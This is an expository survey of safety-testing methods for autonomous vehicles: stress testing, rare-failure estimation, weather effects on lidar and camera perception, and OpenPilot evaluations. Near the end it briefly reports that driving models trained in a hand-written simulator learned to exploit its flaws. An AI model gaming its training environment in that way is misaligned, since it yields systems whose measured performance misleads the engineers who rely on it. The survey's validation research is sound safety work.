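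Flakiness affects how many failures a search finds. Amini and colleagues ran 1,000 random Pylot tests once each and found 19 violations of the distance requirement. When they ran each test ten times and kept the worst result, they found 66. In their earlier count, 64 of the 1,000 tests were flaky on this requirement, so nearly all of these failures seem to have appeared in some runs and not in others. A test that fails with probability 0.1 has a 65% chance (1 − 0.9^10) of failing at least once in ten runs. In a search steered by robustness values, chance variation can also look like progress and draw the search towards scenes that are no more dangerous than others.

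In *Empirically Evaluating Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems in Simulated Environments*, Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin (2025) isolated the simulator's effect by using driving software whose parameters were frozen and whose random choices they could control, so that only CARLA could vary. They ran each of 128 scenarios ten times, and in 31.3% of them the number of violations of at least one safety rule changed between runs. This definition of flakiness is looser than Amini and colleagues', since running one red light in one run and two in the next would count. At one junction, depending on the run, the car got through safely, hit a red car, got stuck, or got stuck and then collided with several vehicles. MetaDrive, a simpler simulator, gave consistent results in every scenario they tried.

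The likely cause is that CARLA runs on a game engine, where calculations can finish in a different order each time, and tiny numerical differences then grow as vehicles react to each other. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) still treats the problem as a significant obstacle, and lists physics calculations, image rendering and parallel processing among the possible sources.

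The obvious remedy is to rerun each counterexample and report how often it fails. Part of falsification then becomes estimating failure rates, but the reruns cost little compared with a day on a test track. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) discusses running tests on two simulators and giving priority to failures that occur in both. This should filter out failures caused by the quirks of one simulator. It offers less protection against errors that the simulators share, for the same reason that Knight and Leveson's separately written programs failed together. If both simulators produce sensor data that are too clean, a detector may pass every test in both and still miss an obstacle in a real room, as the depth-sensor software did.

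## Stress testing laser-based perception in rain, fog and snow

In the model-car tests, simulation missed real failures because its sensor data were too clean. Bad weather makes sensor data messier, but it is hard to test. *From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall* (2026) points out that nobody can schedule real rain or repeat it at a chosen intensity, and that simulators still struggle with the effects of weather on sensors. In 2022, researchers at Stanford University added artificial rain to laser scans that a real car had recorded in clear weather. They used adaptive stress testing, a method engineers first developed for aircraft, to search for rain that would make the software lose track of other vehicles or mispredict their movements.

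### A reward for failure and for probability

At each time step of a run, a search program picks a disturbance, such as a pedestrian's change of pace or an error in a sensor reading. The simulator applies it, the system under test responds, and the run continues until the system fails or time runs out. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, describe this as a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical form for a series of choices. The state s is the condition of the simulated world and the system at that moment, and the action x is the disturbance. The simulator determines the next state. After each step the search program receives a reward, and it tries to make the total as large as possible:

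- R_E if the run has ended in a failure
- −d if the run has ended without one
- log p(x | s) at every other step

R_E is a fixed bonus, which can be zero. The miss distance d measures how far the run was from failing, and p(x | s) is the probability of the disturbance under the base distribution. The logarithm of a probability below one is negative, so every disturbance lowers the total reward, and less probable disturbances lower it more.

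A run that fails after T steps therefore earns

log p(x₀ | s₀) + … + log p(x_{T−1} | s_{T−1}) + R_E

The sum of the logarithms is the logarithm of the product of the probabilities. If the disturbances at different steps are independent, as Lee and colleagues assume, that product is the probability of the whole sequence. Since R_E is the same for every failure, the failing run with the highest total is also the most probable. For example, three disturbances with a probability of 0.1 each have a joint probability of 0.001 and score −6.9. One disturbance with a probability of 0.01 and two with a probability of 0.5 have a joint probability of 0.0025 and score −6.0, so the second sequence ranks higher in the search.

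This works only if the gap between R_E and −d is large. The most probable run is usually one without a failure, and the search would converge on that run if the penalty for missing a failure were small.

A failure rate is the total probability of all failing paths, so finding the most probable one isn't enough to calculate it. Suppose the most probable path has a probability of one in a million, and 10,000 others have a probability of one in ten million each. The others have a total probability of one in a thousand, which is a thousand times that of the most probable path. With continuous disturbances, a path has only a probability density, whose value depends on the units of measurement. Lee and colleagues report a density of 5.3 × 10^−18 for one aircraft encounter and treat it only as an unnormalised measure of likelihood.

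### From aircraft encounters to camera images

Lee and colleagues tested prototypes of ACAS X, which the US Federal Aviation Administration was developing to replace the collision-avoidance system in airliners. ACAS X tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. The agency supplied it as a compiled program with a hidden internal state, so the search controlled only the seeds of the simulator's random number generator. The search could return to any earlier point in a run by replaying the same seeds. This requires a simulator that always gives the same result for the same seeds, which the driving simulator CARLA often does not.

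Monte Carlo tree search, the search method, builds a tree of possible sequences. It mostly extends branches that have scored well, but gives a bonus to those it has seldom tried. In 100 encounters between two aircraft, it found 18 near mid-air collisions, in which the aircraft came within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. Random sampling found none in the same computing time. In several cases the aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds that a simulated pilot took to respond to the first instruction, so the response brought them closer together. The researchers chose starting positions likely to lead to a near-collision and searched each one up to 2,000 times, so the 18% is not an accident rate.

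Koren, Alsaif and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles*, applied the method to a car approaching a crosswalk. The car followed a simple driving rule, while the search controlled the pedestrians' acceleration and the errors in their measured positions and speeds. In two of the three scenarios, the researchers judged the pedestrian to be at fault for walking into the car's path, so the collisions gave the car's designer nothing to fix. The third exposed a flaw in the driving rule, which ignored pedestrians until they were in the road. The researchers suggested counting only collisions for which the car was responsible, but this would require a formal model of blame.

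Neither study tested learned perception. *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing* (Julian, Lee and Kochenderfer, 2020) tested a small network that steered a simulated Cessna along a taxiway from wing-camera images, much as TaxiNet does. In 400 ordinary runs, the aircraft was never much more than a metre off the centreline after 20 seconds. The search then changed the brightness of the pixels. Even after shrinking, each image had 128 pixels, which was too many to search one by one, so the search set a limit on how much any pixel could change. A program called Marabou then calculated the change within that limit that would alter the steering most. Marabou needs access to the network's parameters, so this was not purely a black-box test.

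On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, the search found no failure with changes of up to 0.027, but at 0.028 it found one that sent the aircraft off the taxiway. In a failure at 0.035, the aircraft first turned right and then swung sharply left, crossing the centreline in a gap between two painted dashes. When the researchers replayed the attack from other starting points, the aircraft reached the taxiway's edge only if it crossed the centreline at a gap. The system was vulnerable where paint was missing, as TaxiNet was at the runway crossing.

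### Adding rain to recorded scans

The Stanford study, *How Do We Fail?* (Delecki, Itkina and colleagues, 2022), used 123 clear-weather scenes from nuScenes, a public collection of driving recordings. Each scene lasts 20 seconds and contains 20 laser scans a second, with the true positions of the surrounding vehicles marked. The researchers added the weather with LISA, a program that takes a rain rate and applies the physics of light scattering. It deletes some points at random, shifts the measured distance of others, and adds false points where the beam would have bounced off a drop. The researchers modified LISA to accept a random seed and to report how probable each disturbance was. LISA can also simulate fog and snow, but the large experiment used only rain.

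The system under test had three parts. PointPillars, a neural network, detected vehicles in each scan. AB3DMOT linked the detections over time using a Kalman filter, a standard formula for combining a prediction with a new measurement. CoverNet, another neural network, predicted each vehicle's path by choosing from a fixed set of candidates. A tracking failure meant the system lost a vehicle or estimated its position with an error of more than 2 metres. A prediction failure meant all five of CoverNet's most confident paths ended more than 15 metres from where the vehicle actually went. Errors that also occurred without rain did not count as failures.

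The researchers compared adaptive stress testing with random search and ISO. Adaptive stress testing used up to 2,000 iterations of tree search per scene, and random search used the same number of iterations. ISO is an adversarial attack that uses the detector's internal workings to find the points the detector relies on most, then deletes them. The researchers defined heavy rain as 20 to 40 millimetres an hour and lighter rain as 5 to 15.

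| Failure sought | Search | Scenes with a failure | Points removed from the vehicle | Observations up to the failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking or prediction | ISO attack | 69.1% | 8.1% | 5.8 |
| Tracking or prediction | Random, heavy rain | 25.1% | 0.047% | 12.2 |
| Tracking or prediction | Stress testing, heavy rain | 51.2% | 0.041% | 7.5 |
| Tracking or prediction | Random, lighter rain | 22.1% | 0.031% | 13.9 |
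| Tracking or prediction | Stress testing, lighter rain | 31.7% | 0.027% | 8.6 |
| Prediction only | Random, lighter rain | 21.9% | 0.052% | 16.5 |
| Prediction only | Stress testing, lighter rain | 29.3% | 0.077% | 9.5 |

ISO found failures in the most scenes, but only by deleting far more of each vehicle from the laser data than the simulated rain did, and it found no prediction failures. When both tracking and prediction failures counted, all the failures that the methods found were in tracking, because the system lost vehicles before it could mispredict their motion.

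In heavy rain, adaptive stress testing found failures in twice as many scenes as random search, a difference too large to be explained by chance. The differences in lighter rain were smaller and, with 123 scenes, could be partly due to chance. Stress testing also took longer, at 90 minutes per scene compared with 60 for random search. Plots by Delecki and colleagues show that the prediction failures found by stress testing generally had higher likelihoods than those found by random search.

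The percentages are the shares of scenes in which a search found at least one failure, not the chance that the system fails in rain. The random search found no failure in about three quarters of the scenes, after trying about 2,000 sequences of heavy rain in each. By the 3/n rule, the chance of failure in each of those scenes was probably below 0.15%. Stress testing still found a failure in at least 32 of those scenes.

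A car in a recording can't brake or swerve in response to an error, so the experiment could not show whether any of these errors would have caused a crash. In one scene, the car was waiting at a traffic light when the vehicle to its left started driving straight ahead. With the rain added, the detections made that vehicle seem to turn right, and CoverNet predicted that it would cut in front of the car. The researchers thought this might have made a self-driving car brake hard unnecessarily.

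### Fifteen missing points

A smaller experiment by Delecki and colleagues shows a failure frame by frame. They picked one vehicle that was turning left and gradually disappearing from the laser's view. They removed each laser point on the vehicle with probability 0.1 instead of simulating rain.

At first the search removed points in every frame, but it later found ways to cause a failure with less disturbance. The final sequence left the first frames unchanged, and in those frames the detector gave the vehicle's position and heading correctly. In the third frame, the search removed 15 points from the front of the vehicle. The detector still found the vehicle but got its heading wrong by almost 180 degrees, and CoverNet then predicted that it would drive off in the opposite direction. The ISO attack removed 112 points across all the frames, and the detector never detected the vehicle.

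As in Tempe, a test of detection alone would have missed the failure, which appeared one stage later, in the prediction.

The sequence is also a strange example of a "most probable" failure. If the vehicle had 100 points, the rule would typically remove about ten in each frame and would leave only about one frame in 38,000 untouched. Yet an untouched frame is more probable than any other *particular* frame. Similarly, if a coin lands heads 90% of the time, the most probable sequence of 100 tosses is all heads, even though that sequence rarely occurs. So even if the search finds the most probable failure path, that path may look quite unlike the failures that occur in practice.

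### Many versions of one failure

The reward includes the same bonus for every failure and is higher for more probable failures. Once the search has found one way to break the system, refining it raises the reward more than looking for another. An engineer may therefore receive a hundred failures that all need the same repair.

In *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, Delecki, Schlichting and colleagues (2024) measured how much this matters and proposed an alternative. Their method generates sequences of disturbances with a diffusion model, a neural network that learns to turn random noise into samples resembling its training data. The method first draws sequences from the base distribution, runs them and records the robustness values. It then trains the model on the runs that came closest to failure, uses it to generate sequences intended to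 have still lower values, and runs those. It repeats this with a stricter threshold each time until only actual failures meet it.

To check the results, the researchers collected 1,000 failures per problem by naive Monte Carlo. For a simulated lunar lander, which failed about once in 1.8 million runs, this took two billion runs and the equivalent of 520 days on one processor core. They then measured coverage, the share of those 1,000 failures that had at least one generated sample nearby.

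| Problem and method | Samples that failed | Coverage of known failures |
|---|---|---|
| Lunar lander, adaptive stress testing | 91% | 3% |
| Lunar lander, diffusion model | 67% | 88% |
| F-16 ground-collision avoidance, adaptive stress testing | 41% | 0.2% |
| F-16 ground-collision avoidance, diffusion model | 69% | 98% |

On the lander, adaptive stress testing was better at producing failures, but they varied very little. The lander could drift off the pad to either side, and a search that had converged on drifts to one side would rarely find drifts to the other.

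I'd be wrong to carry these figures straight over to laser scans, and so would a safety engineer.

None of the five test problems included a perception network. The disturbances were errors in a few measured quantities, at most 1,200 numbers per run (for the F-16), whereas a single laser scan has tens of thousands of points. *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) applied the idea to sensor noise in driving, and up to 21% of its samples led to collisions. In one scenario, the cross-entropy method produced too many examples of a rare kind of failure and too few of two others.

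### Where the probabilities come from

The search judges how probable a failure is using the base distribution, so sampling more failures does not help if that distribution is wrong. For ACAS X, Lee and colleagues used a model of aircraft movements built from extensive US radar data, but they judged some of the failures to be rarer than the model implied because it left out the early warnings that make pilots more careful. Koren and colleagues set their pedestrian probabilities by hand. In the rain experiment, LISA supplied probabilities for the effects of rain on the laser, but the paper gives none for the rain rates. How often heavy rain falls depends on the location, so a failure at 40 millimetres an hour might matter in Singapore but hardly ever occur in Phoenix.

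The taxiing results show how much such choices can matter. Julian and colleagues assumed that image changes followed a bell curve, with small changes more probable than large ones. With a limit of 0.028 on the changes, the most likely failure found took 26 steps and had a log-likelihood of −125.8. With a limit of 0.040, it took 11 steps and had a log-likelihood of −98.1. The second failure was more probable under their assumption because it needed fewer changes, even though they were larger, but nobody had measured how often a real camera produces changes of either size.

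The search can also miss the most probable path. At a limit of 0.035, it scored −147.9 with two disturbance sizes to choose from and −249.5 with six, even though the six included the original two and so still allowed the better path.

One response is to learn the base distribution from recordings. Guo, Liu and colleagues (*Evaluation as Evolution*, 2026) trained a diffusion model on recorded traffic and steered it towards collisions while penalising unrealistic behaviour. On nuScenes, this improved collision discovery by 9% over the strongest earlier method, and retraining on the failures made the driving software more robust. However, the study tested driving decisions, not perception. A learned distribution is also least reliable for rare events, because the recordings contain few of them.

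Another approach is to test a grid of conditions without using probabilities. In *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026) at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested five camera-based detectors on a simulated stop sign. They combined three levels each of cloud, rain, fog, sun height and sun direction with four degrees of obstruction, which made 972 scenarios, and then ran 1,056 harsher ones. The car approached at 30 mph, and the detectors' average confidence had to reach 0.75 before the car came within 25.55 metres of the sign, the car's stopping distance on a dry road.

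Among the weather conditions, fog and low sun impaired detection most. But even in clear weather, confidence was still near zero at the stopping distance when a parked ambulance partly hid the sign. In low sun, with an altered sign, confidence rose to 0.82 at about 20 metres and fell to 0.40 three metres later. Vassilev and colleagues also made two drives in a real car, with a person standing in front of the sign. At 10 mph, confidence dropped from 0.85 to 0.15 at about 10 metres and then recovered. At 25 mph, all five detectors missed the sign until the car was inside its stopping distance, so their agreement did not mean they were right.

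A grid covers its chosen conditions evenly, so unlike a stress test, it can't get stuck on one failure. However, each new factor with three levels triples the number of runs, which the researchers called a fundamental limitation. They suggested random sampling or a guided search for future work. They also warned that CARLA simplifies weather and leaves out the motion blur of a real camera.

Real bad-weather data would settle some of these doubts, but it is scarce. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that one established fog test set, Foggy Driving, has 101 real images. By the 3/n rule, a detector that made no mistakes on them could still fail on almost 3% of such images.

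*Understanding and Repairing Cooperative Perception under Adverse Weather* (2026) tested laser-based detection in natural rain, snow and freezing rain. Ordinary retraining raised the detector's score for cars in clear weather from 26.9 to 41.3 out of 100, but the score in bad weather fell from 25.7 to 25.2.

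## Estimating the chance of a highway accident in simulation

A stress test can show that heavy rain makes a tracker lose a vehicle, but a regulator or an insurer will want to know how often the car crashes. In 2018, O'Kelly and colleagues tried to estimate the crash rate for a short stretch of highway in California. They searched for dangerous runs with the cross-entropy method, which Fremont's team later used on TaxiNet, and weighted those runs by a base distribution to calculate the rate.

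### Six cars on Interstate 80

The simulated road is about 2 km of Interstate 80 in Emeryville, where the US Department of Transportation had recorded real traffic on video. O'Kelly and colleagues rebuilt it from surveyors' records and satellite images and rendered the scenes with a game engine. The car under test shares the road with five others.

Those five imitate the recorded drivers. The training method, generative adversarial imitation learning, uses two neural networks. One drives, and the other takes a situation and an action and classifies them as coming from the recordings or from the first network. The driving network is rewarded when its behavior is classified as recorded. O'Kelly and colleagues trained several driving networks and fitted a bell curve to the 404 numbers in their last layer, so that each draw from the curve gives a slightly different way of driving. A peer reviewer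 of their paper asked how accurately these models predict real drivers. The published version cites earlier work in which the same kind of model resembled real traffic in its rates of lane changes, hard braking and collisions.

The conditions x of a run consist of those 404 numbers plus each car's starting position, heading and speed. The researchers took the driving styles from data but assumed the rest. Every car starts within the same 40 metres of road, at 10 to 20 metres per second (about 22 to 45 mph) and no more than 25 cm from the middle of its lane. Because the cars start so close together, the result is a rate for that situation, not a rate per hour of ordinary driving.

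The researchers tested two driving systems. The first relies mainly on lidar. In the second, a neural network steers using the simulated camera image, while lidar controls the throttle.

The safety measure is the smallest time-to-collision in the run, where time-to-collision is how long two vehicles would take to meet if they carried on as they were. O'Kelly and colleagues measured it from the centre of the car and stopped the simulation on contact, so a crash does not score zero. If the car's centre is 2.5 metres behind its front bumper and the car is closing on the one ahead at 5 metres per second, the time-to-collision at impact is 0.5 seconds. Some crashes scored 0.56 seconds, while a run that scored 0.23 might or might not have contained a crash. Sideswipes score lowest because the centre of a car is nearer to its sides than to its ends. A threshold of 0.2 seconds therefore selects a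 mixture of sideswipes and very close calls, and misses many gentler rear-end crashes.

### The cross-entropy method, step by step

The cross-entropy method works towards the ideal proposal, the base distribution restricted to dangerous runs, in rounds. For the lidar system, each round went as follows:

1. Draw 5,000 sets of conditions from the current proposal q and run the car on each.
2. Rank the runs by their smallest time-to-collision and keep the most dangerous 1%, which is 50 runs. Once more than 1% fall below the final threshold, keep all of those instead.
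3. Give each kept run the weight p₀(x)/q(x), so that the search favours dangers that are probable in use over freakish ones.
4. Refit the proposal to the kept runs, by choosing the new distribution that makes this sum as large as possible:

Σ (p₀(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ)) · log q_new(xᵢ)

The researchers blended the kept runs with the old proposal in a ratio of 80 to 20 so that one odd batch could not misdirect the search. After 100 rounds, they chose the proposal whose worst 1% of runs had been the most dangerous. They drew 100,000 new runs from it and estimated the failure rate with the usual importance-sampling weights.

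They also restricted the proposal, letting the centre of its bell curve for driving styles shift by at most 0.01 in each of the 404 numbers. A run's weight is a product with one factor for each number that varies, so small errors compound quickly. If each of 404 factors were off by 5% in the same direction, the product would be off by a factor of more than 300 million.

The final proposals produced traffic that made sense. Other vehicles boxed in the car under test, the vehicles behind it drove about 20% faster, and changes in driving style made risky lane changes and hard braking more common.

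### How much the search saved

The table gives the estimated number of dangerous runs per 100,000 for the lidar system at four thresholds, with standard errors.

| Method | 0.14 s | 0.15 s | 0.19 s | 0.20 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Monte Carlo, 1.3 million runs | 1.24 ± 0.31 | 8.06 ± 0.79 | 133 ± 3.2 | 186 ± 3.8 |
| Cross-entropy, 100,000 runs | 1.98 ± 0.89 | 6.61 ± 1.5 | 108 ± 9.5 | 164 ± 14 |
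| Naive Monte Carlo, 100,000 runs | 2.0 ± 1.4 | 10 ± 3.2 | 132 ± 11.5 | 185 ± 13.6 |

O'Kelly and colleagues reported that their method produced 2 to 20 times as many dangerous runs as naive Monte Carlo. Precision does not improve by the same factor, because the extra runs carry less weight in the estimate. At the 0.15-second threshold, the standard error was about half that of naive Monte Carlo, which would need roughly four times as many runs to match it. At 0.20 seconds, where danger is less rare, precision did not improve.

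These comparisons also leave out the runs used in the search. The search took a hundred rounds of 5,000 runs, which adds 500,000 to the 100,000 in the table. If the researchers had used all 600,000 runs for naive Monte Carlo, its standard error would have been lower than the other method's at all four thresholds. At 0.15 seconds it would have been about 1.2, compared with 1.5, and at 0.14 seconds about 0.45, compared with 0.89.

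This search did not reduce the total computation needed for a single estimate of one system. It might do so if the developer reused the proposal on later versions of the software, or if a much smaller search were enough. There is some evidence that a smaller search could be enough. O'Kelly and colleagues used 20 rounds of 1,000 runs for the camera-based system, and they saw similar behaviour with as few as 100 runs a round.

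### Low estimates for the camera system

For the camera-based system, the estimates per 100,000 runs were as follows.

| Method | 0.22 s | 0.23 s | 0.24 s | 0.25 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, 50,000 runs | 5.9 ± 1.8 | 13.0 ± 2.9 | 19.0 ± 3.1 | 45.2 ± 13.5 |
| Naive Monte Carlo, 50,000 runs | 11.3 ± 4.6 | 20.6 ± 6.2 | 43.2 ± 9.0 | 67.5 ± 11.3 |

(The published caption attributes these figures to the lidar system. It is word for word the caption of the lidar table, and the surrounding text discusses the camera system, so this looks like a copying mistake.)

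The cross-entropy estimate is lower at all four thresholds, either because of noise or because the search missed some of the failures. The thresholds share samples, so this agreement is weaker evidence than four independent results would be. For example, a run that scores 0.21 counts in all four columns. The gaps are 1.1, 1.1, 2.5 and 1.3 combined standard errors. Only the 2.5 gap, at 0.24 seconds, is large enough to be suspicious, and a gap that large is more likely to appear by chance among four comparisons than in a single one.

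The lidar results suggest the same thing, though. The cross-entropy estimate was lower than the benchmark from 1.3 million naive runs at three of the four thresholds, and at 0.19 seconds it was low by 2.5 standard errors. Chance could explain either gap alone, but it is a less plausible explanation for both.

The standard errors also suggest that the cross-entropy search had moved away from some of the dangerous runs. Between 0.24 and 0.25 seconds, the estimate for the camera system more than doubles and its standard error rises from 3.1 to 13.5. Such large jumps must come from a few runs with large weights. The published figures imply that at least one run in that band had a weight above 3, whereas the weights of the runs below 0.24 seconds averaged about a quarter or less. A weight above 3 means that the proposal made the run less than a third as likely as it is under the base distribution.

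The learned distributions of starting conditions had about half the variance of the original ones. If a car's starting position narrows symmetrically by that much, a position 5% of the way in from the edge of its range becomes about 40 times rarer. Runs with two cars in such positions become about 1,700 times rarer, and a sample of 50,000 may contain none. An estimate that depends on rare runs with heavy weights is usually too low and occasionally much too high. Its standard error is computed from the same sample, so it tends to be too small when those runs are missing.

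Missed failures seem the more likely explanation, but the published data aren't enough to settle the question. A benchmark of about a million naive runs would settle it, but O'Kelly and colleagues give none for the camera system, whose simulations ran about 15 times slower. They describe their estimates for that system as better calibrated than the naive ones. Smaller standard errors don't establish better calibration, and at 0.25 seconds their standard error was larger than the naive one.

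The experiment also tested learned perception only indirectly. It varied the positions, speeds and behaviour of the other cars but included no changes in weather or lighting and no sensor faults, so the steering network received clean camera images of different traffic arrangements. More runs could not have shown whether low sun would make the network fail.

### OpenPilot in glare and rain

Two of the same researchers added weather the following year and tested a product that people could buy. OpenPilot is open-source driver-assistance software from the company comma.ai. It runs on a device with a camera behind the windscreen and steers, accelerates and brakes while the driver supervises. By 2019 it was in more than 4,500 vehicles and had driven over 10 million miles. Norden, O'Kelly and Sinha connected it to the CARLA simulator in *Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety*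 (2019). They took the clock signal from the simulator and ran OpenPilot's control components in a fixed order, which should have removed some of the flakiness that Amini and colleagues later measured.

The scenario again had six cars, this time on a kilometre of highway for at most ten seconds. The search could also vary the height of the sun, the cloud, the rain and the water on the road, which brought x to 426 numbers. With so many, the researchers gave up on the cross-entropy method and used adaptive multilevel splitting, which breaks a rare event into a chain of commoner ones. Let f be the smallest time-to-collision and let L₁, L₂ and so on be ever stricter thresholds. Then

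p = P(f < L₁) · P(f < L₂, given f < L₁) · P(f < L₃, given f < L₂) · …

The method estimates a small probability as a product of larger ones. A probability of 1 in 10,000, for example, is the product of four probabilities of 1 in 10, each of which is easy to estimate. The method starts with a few hundred runs drawn from the base distribution, discards the safest, and replaces them with copies of the more dangerous ones. It then makes random changes to the copies' conditions, accepting only changes that keep the run's safety score below the current threshold and fit the base distribution. Then it tightens the threshold and repeats. The method doesn't use importance weights, so very large weights can't distort the estimate. However, the search explores outward from its starting runs, and the researchers acknowledged that it can miss a kind of failure that none of those runs leads to.

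Norden and colleagues counted a run as a failure if the time-to-collision fell below 0.1 seconds. OpenPilot failed in about 1 run in 10,000. Each run covers 200 metres (ten seconds at 20 metres per second), so this is about one failure per 2,000 km, or 1,250 miles. Splitting reduced the variance by up to ten times compared with naive Monte Carlo, but naive Monte Carlo was better for events more common than about 1 in 1,000. They then trained a neural network on the failures and used it as a proposal distribution, which reduced the variance about a hundredfold. This comparison was fair, because naive Monte Carlo got as many runs as the proposal and the search that produced it combined.

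The failures fell into four groups, according to whether sun or rain caused them and whether the cars were moving at similar or very different speeds. In one run, direct sunlight on the camera hid a blue car ahead, and OpenPilot drove into the back of it. In another, rain made OpenPilot misjudge the edges of the lane.

The debug output from one of the sunlight crashes shows that the blinded vision network gave a highly uncertain estimate of where the car ahead was. The planning software used the average of the estimated positions, which had shifted well forward, and made little allowance for the uncertainty. It therefore calculated a gap ahead and accelerated. As in Tempe, the failure arose from how perception and the software that used it worked together, so testing either part separately could have missed it.

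At a rate of one failure per 1,250 miles, the 10 million miles already driven would have contained about 8,000 such failures, yet Norden and colleagues noted a lack of publicly discussed incidents. Part of the discrepancy is that the simulation had no human driver to take over. Most cars with OpenPilot also had radar, which CARLA could not simulate at the time, and the threshold counted some near misses as failures.

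The weather must account for some of it too. The researchers set its probabilities by hand, and under their formula it rained in about 42% of runs, at 70 or more on CARLA's scale. Rain caused a good share of the failures, so realistic weather probabilities would change the estimate, and the error bars don't account for this.

### A ladder of distributions

Multilevel splitting changes its copies at random, without knowing which changes would make a run more dangerous. Sinha, O'Kelly and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Bridge Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, tried to give the search a sense of direction. Their method also climbs from ordinary runs to failures, but replaces the hard thresholds with a gradual penalty. With γ as the score below which a run counts as a failure, each rung of the ladder is the distribution proportional to

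p₀(x) · exp(−β · max(0, f(x) − γ))

When β is zero, this is the base distribution. As β grows, safe runs become less likely until only failures are left. The method raises β in steps, each of which shrinks the total probability to about 30% of its previous value, so a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 takes nine or ten steps. At each step, it moves the samples using the slope of f, which shows which small changes lower the score fastest. It then estimates the ratio of the new total probability to the previous one, and multiplies these ratios together to estimate the failure rate. The estimate varies less when neighbouring distributions overlap, so a neural network reshapes them until they do.

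The table gives typical relative errors over ten trials. All the methods had the same budget on each problem, between 71,000 and 101,000 runs.

| Problem | True failure rate | Naive Monte Carlo | Multilevel splitting | Neural bridge sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hill-climbing car | 16 per million | 49% | 74% | 31% |
| Rocket landing, first design | 23 per million | 105% | 18% | 10% |
| Rocket landing, second design | 240 per million | 29% | 12% | 9% |
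| Racing game, first agent | about 25 per million | 104% | 101% | 48% |
| Racing game, second agent | about 9.5 per million | 98% | 90% | 35% |

A small neural network controlled the hill-climbing car, and other researchers had proved that it always succeeds from a range of starting positions at rest. When Sinha and colleagues gave the car a tiny random push at the start, which the proof did not cover, it failed 16 times in a million. The failures lie in a thin, crooked region of the possible starting conditions. Splitting searched this region poorly and did worse than naive Monte Carlo, even though it is the more sophisticated method.

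The racing game is closest to learned perception because both agents drive from images. In two million runs, the first agent averaged 903 and the second 899, so someone choosing by average would see a tie or slightly prefer the first. But the first agent scored disastrously low about 2.6 times as often, with about 50 such failures to the second's 19. These counts are small, but chance would rarely produce a difference that large.

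Even so, errors of 48% and 35% are large. One trial per agent would often have failed to separate the agents, and the comparison needed roughly all ten. The rendering software also didn't provide the slope of f, so the researchers fitted a statistical approximation of f and used its slope instead. The test varied only the layout of the track and, as in the Interstate 80 test, did not degrade the images.

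### Stopped cars

Sinha and colleagues warn that a gap between the assumed base distribution and the real world could lead to overconfidence. OpenPilot may be a later example.

In September 2026 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration opened an investigation into OpenPilot after five crashes that killed three people and injured 11 (Lambert, 2026, *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3*). According to the agency's early information, the cars had failed to detect or respond to stopped or slow vehicles in their lane. One of the fatal crashes seems to have happened in Louisiana in February 2026, when a Toyota hit a parked police car with its warning lights on and two passengers in the back seat died, according to IT之家's *第三方后装智驾闯大祸* (2026).

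In the 2019 test, every car began at 15 to 25 metres per second, so a parked police car had zero probability at the start of a run. No sampling method can find a failure in conditions that the base distribution excludes. Stationary vehicles were hardly an obscure case to omit, since driver-assistance systems have long had trouble with them and comma.ai's own website warns about them.

It is too early to blame the software for the crashes. The investigation is preliminary, and 汽车商业评论's *三人死亡，这家想做自动驾驶界“安卓”的公司被查* (2026) points out that a device can be on without OpenPilot controlling the car. Some of the cars may also have been running modified versions of OpenPilot, and the Toyota in Louisiana had one called FrogPilot.

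The 2019 estimate also could not have covered the software now in use. Norden and colleagues had blamed the planner for trusting uncertain positions. In 2025, comma.ai removed that type of planner from steering and from an experimental mode that also controls speed, according to its release notes, *openpilot 0.10*. The ordinary mode kept an older method of following the car ahead. For that mode, comma.ai found that it had been ignoring 78% of low-speed images when training the network to detect a car in front, and it reduced this share to 52%. It checked the result on 25 simulated approaches to a stopped car.

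The software changed again in the next series, which used a driving model that comma.ai trained entirely in a neural-network simulator. The release notes, *openpilot 0.11*, explain that models trained in the earlier, hand-written simulator had learned to exploit its flaws. By late 2026 comma.ai's home page, *make driving chill*, advertised more than 414 million miles in over 30,000 cars, a total that covers all these versions.

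## Estimating how often a camera detector's errors lead to a crash

O'Kelly's team and Norden and colleagues tested camera networks on images rendered by a game engine, so the failure rates they found depended partly on how the networks responded to those images. In *Testing Rare Downstream Safety Violations via Upstream Adaptive Sampling*, Innes and Ramamoorthy (2022) measured a detector's mistakes on photographs of real traffic, then simulated those mistakes instead of rendering images.

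The test case was an automatic braking system in the CARLA simulator. Two cars start at 70 km/h, 15 metres apart, and the one in front stops abruptly. The car behind brakes hard whenever its detector reports an obstacle within 10 metres. Coming within 2 metres counts as a crash. Each run lasts five seconds, with 20 camera frames a second, and only the detector's hits and misses vary between runs.

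### Simulating mistakes instead of images

The detector was YOLO-V3, a neural network trained on KITTI, a public collection of traffic photographs. A network trained on photographs might miss a car in CARLA's rendered images because the paint looks artificial, or find one easily because the scene lacks the clutter of a real street. Training a second detector on rendered images would not solve this problem, because its failures may not match those of the first. Rendering also makes each simulation require about ten times as much computation.

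A perception error model is a statistical model of a detector's mistakes that replaces the detector in simulation. In *PEM*, Piazzoni, Cherian and colleagues (2023) define the model's output as the true surroundings plus an error, and *Approaches to Analysis and Design of AI-Based Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) uses the same form. The model needs only a few facts about the scene, which any simulator can supply.

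Innes and Ramamoorthy ran YOLO on the KITTI photographs and matched its detections to 37,498 labelled obstacles. They then trained a small network to predict the chance of detection from an obstacle's type, position, orientation and occlusion (how much of it other objects hide). If the network gives the car ahead a 98% chance of detection in a simulated frame, a random draw with that probability determines whether the braking system receives a detection.

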